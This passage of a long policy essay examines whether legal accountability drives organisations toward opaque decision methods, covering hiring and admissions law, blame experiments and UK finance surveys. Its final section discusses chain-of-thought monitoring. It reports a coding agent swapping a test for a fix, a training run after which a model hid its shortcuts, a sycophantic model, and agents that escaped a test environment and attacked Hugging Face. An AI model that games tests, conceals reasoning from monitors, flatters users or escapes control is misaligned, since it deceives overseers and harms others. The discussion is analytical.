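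Rose found several decisions that he thought the government should have read. In two of them, AT&T had validated raters' structured assessments of candidates, which had a correlation of 0.36 with later performance. The American Psychological Association told the Court that employers could validate subjective judgements if they recorded them systematically. In Rose's view, validation becomes impossible only when an employer does not record which factors it considered and how much weight it gave each. The bank had therefore partly created the problem it objected to, although with 80 employees it would still have struggled to find enough promotions for a statistical study.

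### Whether Watson restored the balance

After *Watson*, employers could no longer avoid disparate-impact claims simply by using subjective selection methods, but four of the eight justices also described evidence rules that would have left those methods with an advantage. A claimant would have to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity, which the four admitted could be harder with subjective criteria. They also thought employers would often find subjective criteria easier to justify than standardised tests. Justice Blackmun, joined by two other justices, warned that employers would stop trying to build neutral selection methods if they could escape liability by using vague criteria.

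In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), the Court adopted much of the four justices' approach and left claimants with the burden of persuasion. Congress returned that burden to employers in the 1991 Act. The Act also lets claimants challenge a whole selection process as one practice if they can show that its parts can't be separated for analysis, which helps them when an employer mixes tests with impressions.

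Discretion still makes large group claims harder to bring. The bank had already benefited from this when the trial court refused to let Watson represent all its black applicants and employees. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class action on behalf of about 1.5 million women whose pay and promotions had depended largely on local managers. The Court said that leaving decisions to local managers was the opposite of a uniform employment practice. By contrast, the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* let an age claim proceed collectively because the applicants had plausibly faced one screening system. The two cases are not fully comparable, because a collective action has to meet a lower standard at that early stage. Still, a single scoring rule gives claimants a common target that they may lack when thousands of managers use their own judgement.

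No survey here shows whether *Watson* led employers back towards formal methods. O'Keefe and Vedder quote Kenneth Willner, a lawyer for employers who spoke at an EEOC meeting in 2007. Willner said that employers looked for objective measures because unchecked subjective decisions could lead to discrimination claims, but that those measures could then become "a potential liability trap". His account suggests that *Watson* gave employers a reason to formalise but left the legal risk of doing so in place, though he was an advocate who wanted the agency to go easier on tests.

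### Michigan's points table

University admissions provide a cleaner comparison, because on one day in June 2003 the Supreme Court ruled on both a legible and a less legible method used at the University of Michigan. The university's main undergraduate college used a 150-point scorecard, on which 100 points normally guaranteed admission. A perfect high school average earned 80 points and a perfect SAT score 12. Applicants from underrepresented racial minorities received 20 points, as much as the difference between a B average and an A average.

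The law school also considered race, but its staff read each file as a whole and gave race no fixed weight. In *Gratz v. Bollinger*, the Court struck down the undergraduate scorecard because it gave every minority applicant the same 20 points without considering each applicant individually. In *Grutter v. Bollinger*, it upheld the law school's method.

The law school may have given race as much weight as the undergraduate college did. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in *Grutter*, showed that each minority group's share of admissions had closely followed its share of applications for several years. He took this as evidence that the school was aiming for proportions while denying it. Outsiders needed years of statistics to infer this, but could read the undergraduate college's 20 points directly from its table.

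In her dissent in *Gratz*, Justice Ginsburg argued that if universities could not consider race openly, they might resort to "winks, nods, and disguises". They might encourage applicants to write about their cultural traditions, for example, and teachers might emphasise a student's background in their recommendations. She preferred Michigan's fully disclosed policy. Rehnquist replied for the majority that she was assuming universities would break the law and proposing to change the law to suit them.

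Michigan dropped the points table within months. Its new undergraduate application asked for more written answers, and the university hired more staff to read the files individually. Race remained a factor but no longer had a published point value. Keeping the table and deleting the line for race would have been cheaper. The university had argued in court that it received too many applications to review each one as the law school did.

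This is the clearest case here of an organisation giving up a legible design because of a legal rule. The date of the change is known, and accuracy or convenience cannot explain it, since the university had defended the table as the practical method. But the Court had more or less told Michigan what to do. The university was complying with the law by adopting the only permitted method of pursuing its goal, so *Gratz* does not show that organisations choose less legible designs when the law also permits legible ones.

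Later events suggest that there are limits to how far a university can disguise a racial preference. Michigan's voters banned such preferences in public universities in 2006, so the University of Michigan could no longer lawfully consider race even in an individual review. Black students' share of its undergraduates fell from about 7 percent in 2006 to about 4 percent in 2021, by the university's own figures. Other things changed in those 15 years, but a university secretly maintaining its old preference would probably not have seen such a fall.

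In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended most of the legal advantage of individual review. It held the admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina unlawful, even though neither used a fixed number of points for race. The Court said universities may still consider an applicant's account of how race affected their life, if the university connects it to a quality such as courage or leadership in that applicant, but may not use essays to bring back the system it had prohibited.

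Explicit and implicit racial preferences are both illegal since the ruling, so universities no longer gain by replacing an explicit preference with an implicit one, but the implicit one is no easier to detect. In the first class admitted afterwards, the share of Black students at MIT fell to 5 percent from an average of 13 percent in recent years, while Yale's stayed at 14 percent. Different applicants, new recruiting efforts or a hidden preference could each explain why Yale's share held steady, but these totals do not show which did.

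Individual review is easier to examine when reviewers write down scores. Harvard's staff rated applicants on academic, personal and other qualities, and the plaintiffs obtained six years of these data and used them as evidence against Harvard. Their expert found that Asian American applicants received lower personal ratings on average, though the two sides' experts disagreed about whether this showed bias. If Harvard had kept only its final decisions, the plaintiffs could still have compared admission rates, but they could not have examined where in the process any difference arose.

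### What New York's missing audits show

Companies facing Local Law 144, New York City's law on hiring software, could decide that the law did not apply to them, which was cheaper than redesigning anything. *Null Compliance* reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audits from only 18 of them, along with 13 notices to applicants.

The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law. Apart from those whose tools fell outside the city's narrow definition, some may have used no hiring software, or stopped using it to avoid the audit. Employers could notify applicants in a job advert, by post or by email, so a missing website notice is particularly weak evidence of a breach. Others may have ignored the law, or commissioned an audit and withheld a bad result.

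The city did little to tell these employers apart. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department also relied mainly on complaints, which rejected applicants are unlikely to make if they don't know that software scored them.

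The fine is up to $500 for the first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so a company that used one unaudited tool every day for a year could in theory owe about $546,000. But the chance of detection is so low that an employer might reasonably fear the legal risk of publishing a poor ratio more than a fine.

The comptroller's findings also make the missing audits weaker evidence about design, because an employer that expects no inspection has little reason to replace a learned model with human judgement, or even to pretend that it has. If the city now enforces the law strictly, some employers that have not published audits should start to do so, and others may begin to document how much discretion their recruiters have. Either response would be more informative than the missing audits.

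### The claim that firms scrap hiring algorithms

The Harvard economist Roland Fryer claimed in March 2026 that firms scrap hiring algorithms for legal reasons. The history of employment tests makes this plausible, and the *Mobley* case gives companies a current reason to worry. But the New York figures can't confirm the claim, because they count published audits rather than the tools that employers have bought, used or abandoned.

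Even a reliable count of abandoned tools would not show why companies abandoned them. A company might scrap an algorithm because an audit found that it rejected qualified women, which is what the law is meant to achieve. Or it might cancel a product because it did not work, and blame its lawyers. The claim matters most for legibility if companies are abandoning tools they could have justified and replacing them with methods that are harder to examine.

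Software vendors' cancellation records could help to show whether New York City's law on hiring software led employers to stop using it. Many national employers use the same software in New York and elsewhere. If they cancelled it only for their New York jobs soon after the city began to enforce the law in July 2023, the law would be the most likely cause. Researchers would then need to find out how the New York offices chose staff afterwards, because the new method could be more legible than most algorithms, such as a written cut-off, or less legible, such as a recruiter's first impression.

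## Experiments and surveys on blame, review and model choice

Records of what employers, universities and platforms did rarely show why an organisation gave up a readable method, but experimenters can vary one possible reason at a time. A lender that drops its scorecard for fear of exposure probably believes that people will blame it more once they see how it decides, and that reviewers find more faults in a design they can read. Researchers have tested versions of both beliefs, mostly on members of the public.

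### Blame for explained decisions

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies with 1,153 people. The first study asked participants how much they blamed an AI system, its developers and its users for a harmful decision, and varied whether the system gave a simple reason. Giving a reason did not change how much participants blamed any of the three. But when the stated reason was openly discriminatory, such as the person's race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more, but not the machine.

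This suggests that a lender is penalized for showing customers a forbidden reason but not for showing them an ordinary one. Naming race as the reason also tells people that discrimination took place, which they might not otherwise have suspected. The experiment therefore supports the idea that exposing discrimination brings a penalty. But the researchers varied an after-the-fact explanation, not the model's design, and a boosted-tree model with an attribution method could produce the same damaging explanation as a scorecard.

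The same three researchers and Jin Keun Jeong had argued in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) that explanations might shift blame from people to the algorithm, because we usually blame whoever seems to have reasons for acting. That would give owners a motive to add explanations to their systems. The 2023 results don't support the idea that blame shifts this way, though Lima and colleagues cite an older study in which people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake.

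In the second study, the researchers varied how fair and how harmful the decision seemed. Blame for developers depended mostly on fairness, and blame for users mostly on harm. A lender that builds its own scorecard is both developer and user, so it could be blamed for both unfairness and harm. A lender that buys a model might share the blame for unfairness with the vendor.

### Discrimination by people and by algorithms

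In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022), Bigman and colleagues told participants about hiring processes that disadvantaged women, and varied whether a person or an algorithm had made the decisions. The eight experiments involved more than 3,900 people in Canada, Norway and the US, according to the summary *We're More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated, and less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable.

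The researchers attribute the difference to people being less inclined to see an algorithm as motivated by prejudice. In an experiment with more than 150 Norwegian tech workers, even those who said they knew more about AI were less outraged by the algorithm. In another experiment, however, participants were angrier if male programmers at a company known for sexism had built the hiring algorithm. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced gender inequality than when their employees did.

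If jurors react the same way, an employer accused of disparate treatment would benefit from saying that software made the decision. The advantage might be smaller for a cut-off that a manager set, because jurors could attribute a motive to the manager. This is a guess, because the experiments compared algorithms with people, not legible algorithms with opaque ones.

The result about motive is also in dispute. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a conference poster by Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), reports four studies with 1,252 people. Participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who committed the same discriminatory act. Bigman worked on both projects, so a difference between research groups is not an obvious explanation for the conflict. Because the results conflict, an employer's lawyer would be unwise to rely on either.

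A more direct test would present every mock juror with the same lender, with the same approval rates and the same penalty for living in certain postcodes. Half would see the penalty as a line in a scorecard. The other half would hear an expert explain that a boosted-tree model had learned to mark those postcodes down. If the first half awarded more damages, the lender would be paying more because its model was legible.

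### Doctors who disagreed with the software

Jury researchers have studied AI more closely in medicine. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, members of the public judged lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, one that left AI out and four that varied what participants learned about it (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

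A study of mock jurors sampled 1,334 US adults, according to AZmed, a company that sells radiology software. When the AI had flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9 percent of the jurors found against the radiologist. In the study's brain-bleed case, 56.3 percent sided with the patient when there was no AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors were more lenient if the AI had missed the problem too or if they learned how often the AI was wrong.

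In 2026, the team used the brain-bleed case again to test whether the way a radiologist used AI affected jurors' judgments. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, 282 mock jurors took part. In one version, the AI flagged the scan first, and the radiologist then read it once and saw no bleed. In the other, the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the AI's result. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, but 74.7 percent of jurors sided with the patient after the single reading and only 52.9 percent after the double one. A gap of 22 points is unlikely to be due to chance, even with about 140 people in each group. The experiment had no group without AI, so the researchers' comparison with the 56.3 percent figure for such cases is less secure.

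Neither experiment varied whether anyone could read how the AI reached its answer. The record of the software's warning counted against the doctor, and a one-line rule that flagged the scan would have left the same record. So the risk comes with using any second opinion. The results give hospitals a reason to record the AI's error rates and to have doctors read scans before they see its output. This is no reason to prefer an opaque model, because jurors judged the doctor less harshly when they learned the error rates, which a hospital can measure for any design.

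### Do people find more errors in a readable model?

Economists' models of opacity usually assume that legibility helps an auditor detect misconduct. The best-known experimental work on this assumption casts doubt on it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) had 3,800 people predict apartment prices with help from a model. The researchers varied only how many features the model used and whether participants could see its workings or just its output.

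People who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting what it would do, but no better at following its advice when the advice was good. When the model made a sizable mistake, people who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting it. The researchers thought the extra information had overloaded them.

A newer and larger trial, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reached a similar result on lending. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults online for *Credit where credit is due*. They built a small decision tree from real credit files and wrote five loan applications, three of which the tree had wrongly refused. Participants imagined being each applicant, chose whether to accept or challenge the decision, and earned money for right answers.

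The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups, each shown a different explanation. The control group saw all the data available about the applicant, with averages for past applicants, but not how the algorithm used them. A second group saw which factors mattered, how much and in which direction. A third saw that, plus the averages for past applicants and the source of each fact. The fourth saw everything the third did, plus the exact rule, in the form "if X is greater than Y, then accept". The table leaves out the second group, whose results were close to the third's except on the last decision, where the second group did a little better.

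| Decision | Data only | Factors and data | Factors, data and exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% judged it correctly | 97% | 97% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong refusal: false record of a debt collection account | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Wrong refusal: only debt collection accounts considered | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Wrong refusal: income ignored | 51% | 36% | 31% |

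Participants could directly check only the first error, a mismatch between the algorithm's data and the applicant's profile, and over 90 percent of every group found it. In the next case, the tree had refused someone who earned £180,000 and was using 11 percent of their available credit, because its decision depended only on debt collection accounts. Showing participants the exact rule cut the share who challenged this decision from 71 to 59 percent. In the last case, the tree did not take into account an income of £280,000, and fewer than a third of those who saw the rule objected.

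Belton and colleagues suggest that when people see a rule, they check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether the rule is good. Of those who saw the rule, 76 percent felt confident about challenging a wrong decision, compared with 72 percent of the control group, even though the control group did better. The control group accepted the correct refusal just as often as the others, so it wasn't simply more suspicious.

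The last two decisions may not have been errors that everyone should have caught. The researchers counted a decision as wrong if it did not match their prediction of missed payments, but a debt collection account is a real warning sign, so someone who read the rule and accepted it may have been persuaded rather than misled. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' finding on clear mistakes doesn't have this problem, and the two trials together are fairly strong evidence that showing people a readable rule does not by itself help them find its faults.

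These results are much weaker evidence about auditors. An auditor has days instead of minutes, can compare thousands of decisions and knows which factors the law forbids. None of the planted errors was a forbidden factor, such as a penalty for certain postcodes, which is the kind of fault a reader should find most easily. If the results carried over to auditors, they would remove one of the main economic reasons to choose an opaque design. But legibility might also help the owner's compliance staff less.

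### What UK financial firms use

Surveys reach the people who choose the models. The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed UK financial firms about machine learning and AI since 2019. Their results are the best usage data available on whether accountability rules reward choosing less legible designs.

In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 118 firms reported on their AI systems. Gradient boosting, the method behind boosted trees, accounted for 32 percent of all uses. Transformer models, which include large language models, came next at 10 percent. Of the firms using AI, 81 percent used some method to explain it. The most common methods were feature importance (a general ranking of the factors) and SHAP.

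Firms widely use opaque models and add explanations to them. *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), by FinRegLab, a nonprofit that studies financial technology, reports that US lenders with machine-learning models also often rely on separate explanation tools to manage them in line with federal credit rules. Where a rule requires reasons, lenders seem more willing to add an explanation tool than to give up the model.

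Lenders may have good reasons to keep complex models. FinRegLab worked with Blattner and Spiess, two of the economists who tested audits on US credit files. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a paper from the project, found that some models, typically more complex ones, performed better than simpler ones across the measures it used. The researchers acknowledge limits in how they built their lending models. Still, a lender with similar results would have a reason to choose boosted trees even without a legal motive.

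In 2024, 46 percent of firms said they only partially understood the AI they used, mostly because of systems they had bought, and 34 percent said they understood it completely. The newest survey, published in October 2026, asked about bought and in-house systems separately. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 77 percent of respondents had deep knowledge of the AI they developed themselves, but only 24 percent had deep knowledge of the AI they bought. For bought systems, 81 percent relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts.

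Bought systems made up 53 percent of the systems that firms rated as highly material in 2026, up from 35 percent in 2024. This shift could make AI less legible, since a bank that buys a model may never see its rules. But regulated firms remain responsible for the systems they buy and must still carry out their own checks on them. Limited transparency also discourages buying. It was called a major constraint on buying AI by 34 percent of respondents, second only to security and resilience at 40 percent, which suggests that those firms would buy more AI if it were more transparent.

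Language models are spreading faster than any other kind of model. Generative AI made up 56 percent of the systems reported in 2026, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), while foundation models, a similar category, made up 17 percent in 2024. The two regulators warn against comparing the years directly because the respondents and questions changed. Little of the growth seems to involve decisions about customers. The most common agents did office tasks or wrote code, and at most 9 percent of firms expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as approving customer outcomes.

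### Whether rules push firms towards simpler models

Many UK financial firms describe regulation as an obstacle to using machine learning. If rules rewarded opacity, firms might instead be expected to describe them as a reason to adopt complex models, or at least as no obstacle. In the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022), 47 percent of the 71 firms that responded said that financial regulation constrained their use of machine learning. Only 5 percent called it a large constraint, and 12 percent a medium one. Half of the firms that felt constrained blamed unclear rules.

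The same firms ranked lack of explainability as their greatest risk from machine learning. They said it could lead to bad outcomes for customers and then to reputational and legal trouble for the firm. They therefore saw an unexplainable model as a source of legal risk, whereas the argument that accountability rules reward opacity requires firms to see it as legal protection.

In the 2024 survey, transparency and explainability constrained 79 percent of firms to some degree, although the survey classed this as a non-regulatory constraint. The Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules that require firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers, constrained 49 percent. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), which covers roundtables the Bank held with firms in late 2025, reports that cautious risk departments and traditional model validation were slowing the use of AI. In the 2026 survey,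 54 percent of respondents had difficulty applying the principles of model risk management to models from vendors.

This is the best behavioural evidence against the claim that accountability rules lead organisations to choose opaque designs. It comes from the firms that make the choice, and their answers were consistent over four years. It makes a general shift to opaque models unlikely in UK finance. However, it shows only modest pressure on complex models, since firms that felt constrained still used boosted trees more than any other type. The rules seem to delay opaque models, and add tools and paperwork to them, more often than they lead firms to return to scorecards.

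The surveys could have missed a smaller effect. They included questions about what held back the use of AI but none about whether any rule encouraged it. They counted AI systems, and the 2022 survey left out simple linear regression, so a bank that replaced a plain scorecard with boosted trees would appear only as a new user of machine learning. The firms were also answering their own regulators, so they had reason not to admit choosing a model because nobody could interpret it.

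Legal differences also limit what UK survey answers can show about US lenders. British equality law still has its own version of disparate impact, so a UK lender can't escape a claim just because its model has no suspicious line to read. US card lenders have had more to gain from opacity since disparate impact was removed from Regulation B in July 2026. UK answers also can't show whether US banks turned to language models after SR 26-2 excluded generative AI from its guidance. FinRegLab has urged US regulators to say which qualities they want in an explanation technique. Until they do, a lender choosing between boosted trees and a scorecard has to guess how much trouble the trees will cause.

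### An experiment on legal burden and design

None of these studies changes the legal burden and then observes which design people choose. Jurors and loan applicants judged systems that someone else had picked, and the surveys did not vary the rules that firms worked under.

Researchers could run such an experiment with credit analysts and managers. Each participant would receive the same file of past loans and submit either a fitted scorecard or a boosted-tree model with an explanation tool. The two options would cost the same. Participants would earn a share of the profit on a second set of loans, minus any fines. In the data, certain postcodes would predict default but also be a close proxy for race. The scorecard would show the postcodes as a line that participants could delete with some loss of accuracy, while the boosted-tree model would learn the same pattern without showing it.

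Each participant would face one of four kinds of review, chosen at random and announced in advance:

| Group | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| No review | Nothing |
| Outcomes | Approval rates for each racial group |
| Contents | The model and the participant's notes, for evidence of intent |
| Reasons | A sample of refusal letters, checked against what the model did |

If exposure drives people to choose opaque models, more of them should choose the trees when reviewers look for evidence of intent than when reviewers count approvals. A review of refusal letters should have the opposite effect. The researchers should also record who keeps the scorecard but deletes the postcode line, which is the response lawmakers hope for. If the contents review mainly led people to delete that line, the rule would be working, even though it burdened the legible design more.

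Professional auditors should carry out the reviews over several rounds, so that participants learn from experience how likely they are to be caught with each design. If the researchers announced the odds, they would be testing whether participants can do the arithmetic in Lambin and Raizonville's model. If half the participants chose the scorecard under the outcomes review, an experiment with about 170 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 35 percent under the contents review. The researchers could also vary how much more accurate the trees are, to measure how much accuracy people will give up to avoid a readable record.

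Even a bonus of a few hundred pounds puts less at stake than the risk of losing a career or facing a lawsuit. A financial supervisor could test higher stakes by phasing in a new inspection of model contents and choosing at random which lenders face it first. It could then compare the next credit models that the early and late groups submit. The trial would be slow because banks replace these models only every few years, and it would detect only a big shift because there are few large lenders.

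## Frontier models: reasoning, behaviour rules and test records

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Lenders can choose a scorecard over boosted trees, but developers of frontier models have no legible alternative, because nobody can write by hand a system that debugs software, summarises contracts and holds a conversation. Lenders may be drawn to these models because bank guidance leaves out generative AI, and doctors because disclaimers keep medical chatbots outside device rules, but neither gap changes how developers build the models.

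Developers choose how much anyone can learn about a model. They decide whether its written reasoning stays readable, whether to write down how they want it to behave, and whether to test it for dangerous abilities and keep the results. Both overseers and claimants' lawyers can use the resulting text.

The models themselves remain mostly unreadable. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand its models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating its internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary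 line of defence.

### Reasoning that people can read

A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. When a problem takes more steps than the model can complete internally between one piece and the next, it has to write down some of the intermediate results, which overseers can read.

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails a test. The agent may write in its reasoning that the repair looks hard and that it will change the test instead. A reviewer or a monitoring model that reads this can stop the agent at that point. Without the reasoning, the reviewer sees only a program that passes its test.

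This works only if models don't tailor their reasoning to the reader. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models are bad at controlling what they write while they think, which makes it harder for them to hide a plan there. This weakness varies between developers. In his forum posts, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controlled its reasoning better than any current model does, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not exist yet.

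Readable reasoning is becoming less informative, for technical reasons. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that the better a model predicts text after pretraining, the more reasoning it can later do without writing it down. Architecture may also matter. *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (Slashdot, 2026) relays a report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do more of its thinking outside the written sequence. A developer that wants a more capable model therefore has a reason to accept less readable reasoning, regardless of the law.

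Law could add another reason, because claimants could ask for stored reasoning as evidence. In the copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. If a chatbot's stored reasoning noted that a user was probably 14 and the chatbot then continued a sexual conversation, that note would be far more damaging than the conversation alone. Jurors might treat it as evidence that the developer knew, or should have known, about the user's age.

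A developer in that position can correct the behaviour, which is what lawmakers would want. It can also delete the reasoning sooner, or train the model not to write such lines. The last is the most worrying. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run that penalised what the model wrote. The model used terms related to cheating 61 percent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

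This result is only an analogy for how companies respond to liability. A firm that loses a case over a candid memo may likewise tell its staff to stop writing candid memos and leave its conduct unchanged. But training adjusts a model directly and repeatedly in response to a score, whereas lawsuits reach a company rarely and years late. Employees can also object, resign or talk to a journalist. The most important difference is that the training run penalised the text itself. Most liability rules penalise harmful conduct and use the text as evidence of it, so a company can avoid the penalty by behaving better as well as by writing less. A training run can't show which of these companies do more often.

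### The Model Spec in court

OpenAI has published a rulebook for its models, the Model Spec, since May 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it is meant to show people what behaviour the company is aiming for. Outsiders can use it to tell whether something a chatbot does is a training failure, because the rules forbid it, or the company's choice, because the rules allow it.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, have built part of their case against OpenAI on that distinction. They sued in August 2025, and their first complaint relied heavily on Adam's conversations with ChatGPT and on the claim that OpenAI had rushed its testing. In October, Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's law firm, added a history of the company's rules:

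| Rules | What the family's lawyers quote |
|---|---|
| Guidelines from 2022 | Self-harm appears in a list of inappropriate content that the model should refuse |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | The model should offer support and crisis resources, and "should not change or quit the conversation" |
| Model Spec, February 2025 | Self-harm is absent from "disallowed content" and comes under risky situations, where the model should "try to prevent imminent real-world harm" |

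The lawyers also present the way the rules are organised as OpenAI's ranking of the risks. The February 2025 version placed some copyright requests under automatic refusal and suicide under extra care. Elsewhere they argue that the rules contradicted each other, since the model had to refuse requests for help with self-harm but also had to "assume best intentions" and not ask users what they meant.

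*Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a statement to the press from the family's side, says the history of the rules "changes the legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". The difference could be worth a lot of money, because a California jury can award punitive damages only if it finds malice, oppression or fraud. A dated series of rule changes is much better evidence of a deliberate choice than a transcript.

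The lawyers' reading is open to challenge. They treat the 2022 guidelines as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the passage they quote covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The press statement claims that the February 2025 version downgraded the prohibition on encouraging self-harm, but the complaint acknowledges that the model still "must not encourage or enable self-harm". A rule against ending the conversation also has an innocent explanation, because a flat refusal can leave a person in crisis with no one to talk to. OpenAI's defence rests mainly on the chats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company denies causing the death and says ChatGPT directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help.

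Whoever is right, the family's lawyers could assemble this history from pages OpenAI had published online. They could not have done so if OpenAI had shaped the model's behaviour only through users' ratings. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Nobody had written a rule telling the model to flatter people, so lawyers would have had no such rule to quote.

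Flattery has become an issue in court even though no rule covers it. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the attorneys general cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged.

So far, the Raine case does not seem to have stopped AI companies from publishing their behaviour rules. In December 2025, two months after the amended complaint, OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec that added principles for users under 18. Anthropic published a new and much longer "constitution" for its Claude models in January 2026. The case may still have affected how rules are worded. Anthropic's document relies more on explained values than on fixed rules, and general language gives a lawyer fewer sentences to present as contradictory.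 But Anthropic says it chose this approach because models apply principles better when they learn the reasons for them, and nothing public suggests that its lawyers asked for the change.

### Meta's leaked guidelines

In August 2025, Meta's private chatbot rules caused it more trouble than OpenAI's public rules had caused OpenAI up to then. Reuters reported that month on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could acceptably say. The rules allowed the chatbots to engage a child in conversations "that are romantic or sensual" and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

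Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called the examples about children erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them. It declined to share the revised version. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation within a day and demanded earlier drafts and the names of those responsible. Later that month, 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies about child safety, and Meta said it would train its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them.

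The text was evidence of a deliberate choice, as Facebook's old slide about "black children" had been. If the only evidence had been a single bad conversation, Meta could have blamed a malfunction. The document also made the repair quick, because Meta could find and delete the offending lines, though that does not by itself change a trained model.

The leak gives other developers a reason to write less down, but writing nothing down is hardly practical. Developers train models by having people or other models grade sample answers, and the graders need instructions. A company without a rulebook would still have grading guides, prompts and emails, which a court can order it to produce. The main thing it would lose is a single record of what it had told its model to do.

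In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. The order covered Meta, whose rules had leaked, but also companies whose rules had not, including Snap, xAI and Character.AI. California has since required operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide and to publish its details, so an operator there can no longer protect itself by having no written rule on the subject.

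### Action without a rulebook

Several developers have faced legal action over what their models did, without an embarrassing rule prompting it. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide sued Character.AI in October 2024 over his conversations with its chatbots. The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) recounts. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations in late 2025 and agreed to settle in January 2026. That same month, Grok generating sexualised images of real people was enough for authorities in California, Britain and the EU to open investigations into it.

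In another case, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed earlier signs of escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint treats this ignorance as part of the fault, so a developer that had recorded less about its agents would have been in no better position.

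Safety promises create legal risks of their own. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight state suits mainly allege unfounded claims of safety. The states cite OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety research, which they say it did not fulfil, and the age rating it gave its app. Texas has also sued under its consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. A developer that promised nothing would be less exposed to this kind of claim, but it would still face claims that don't require a false statement. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California is also suing over the risk to the public.

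Together, these cases suggest that harmful behaviour is enough to bring a developer to court, and that written rules matter mainly afterwards, when the claimant has to prove what the company intended. Having no rulebook is therefore less of an advantage than the Raine and Meta cases imply, though it could still be a large one in a case where punitive damages are the main issue.

### What developers must test and report

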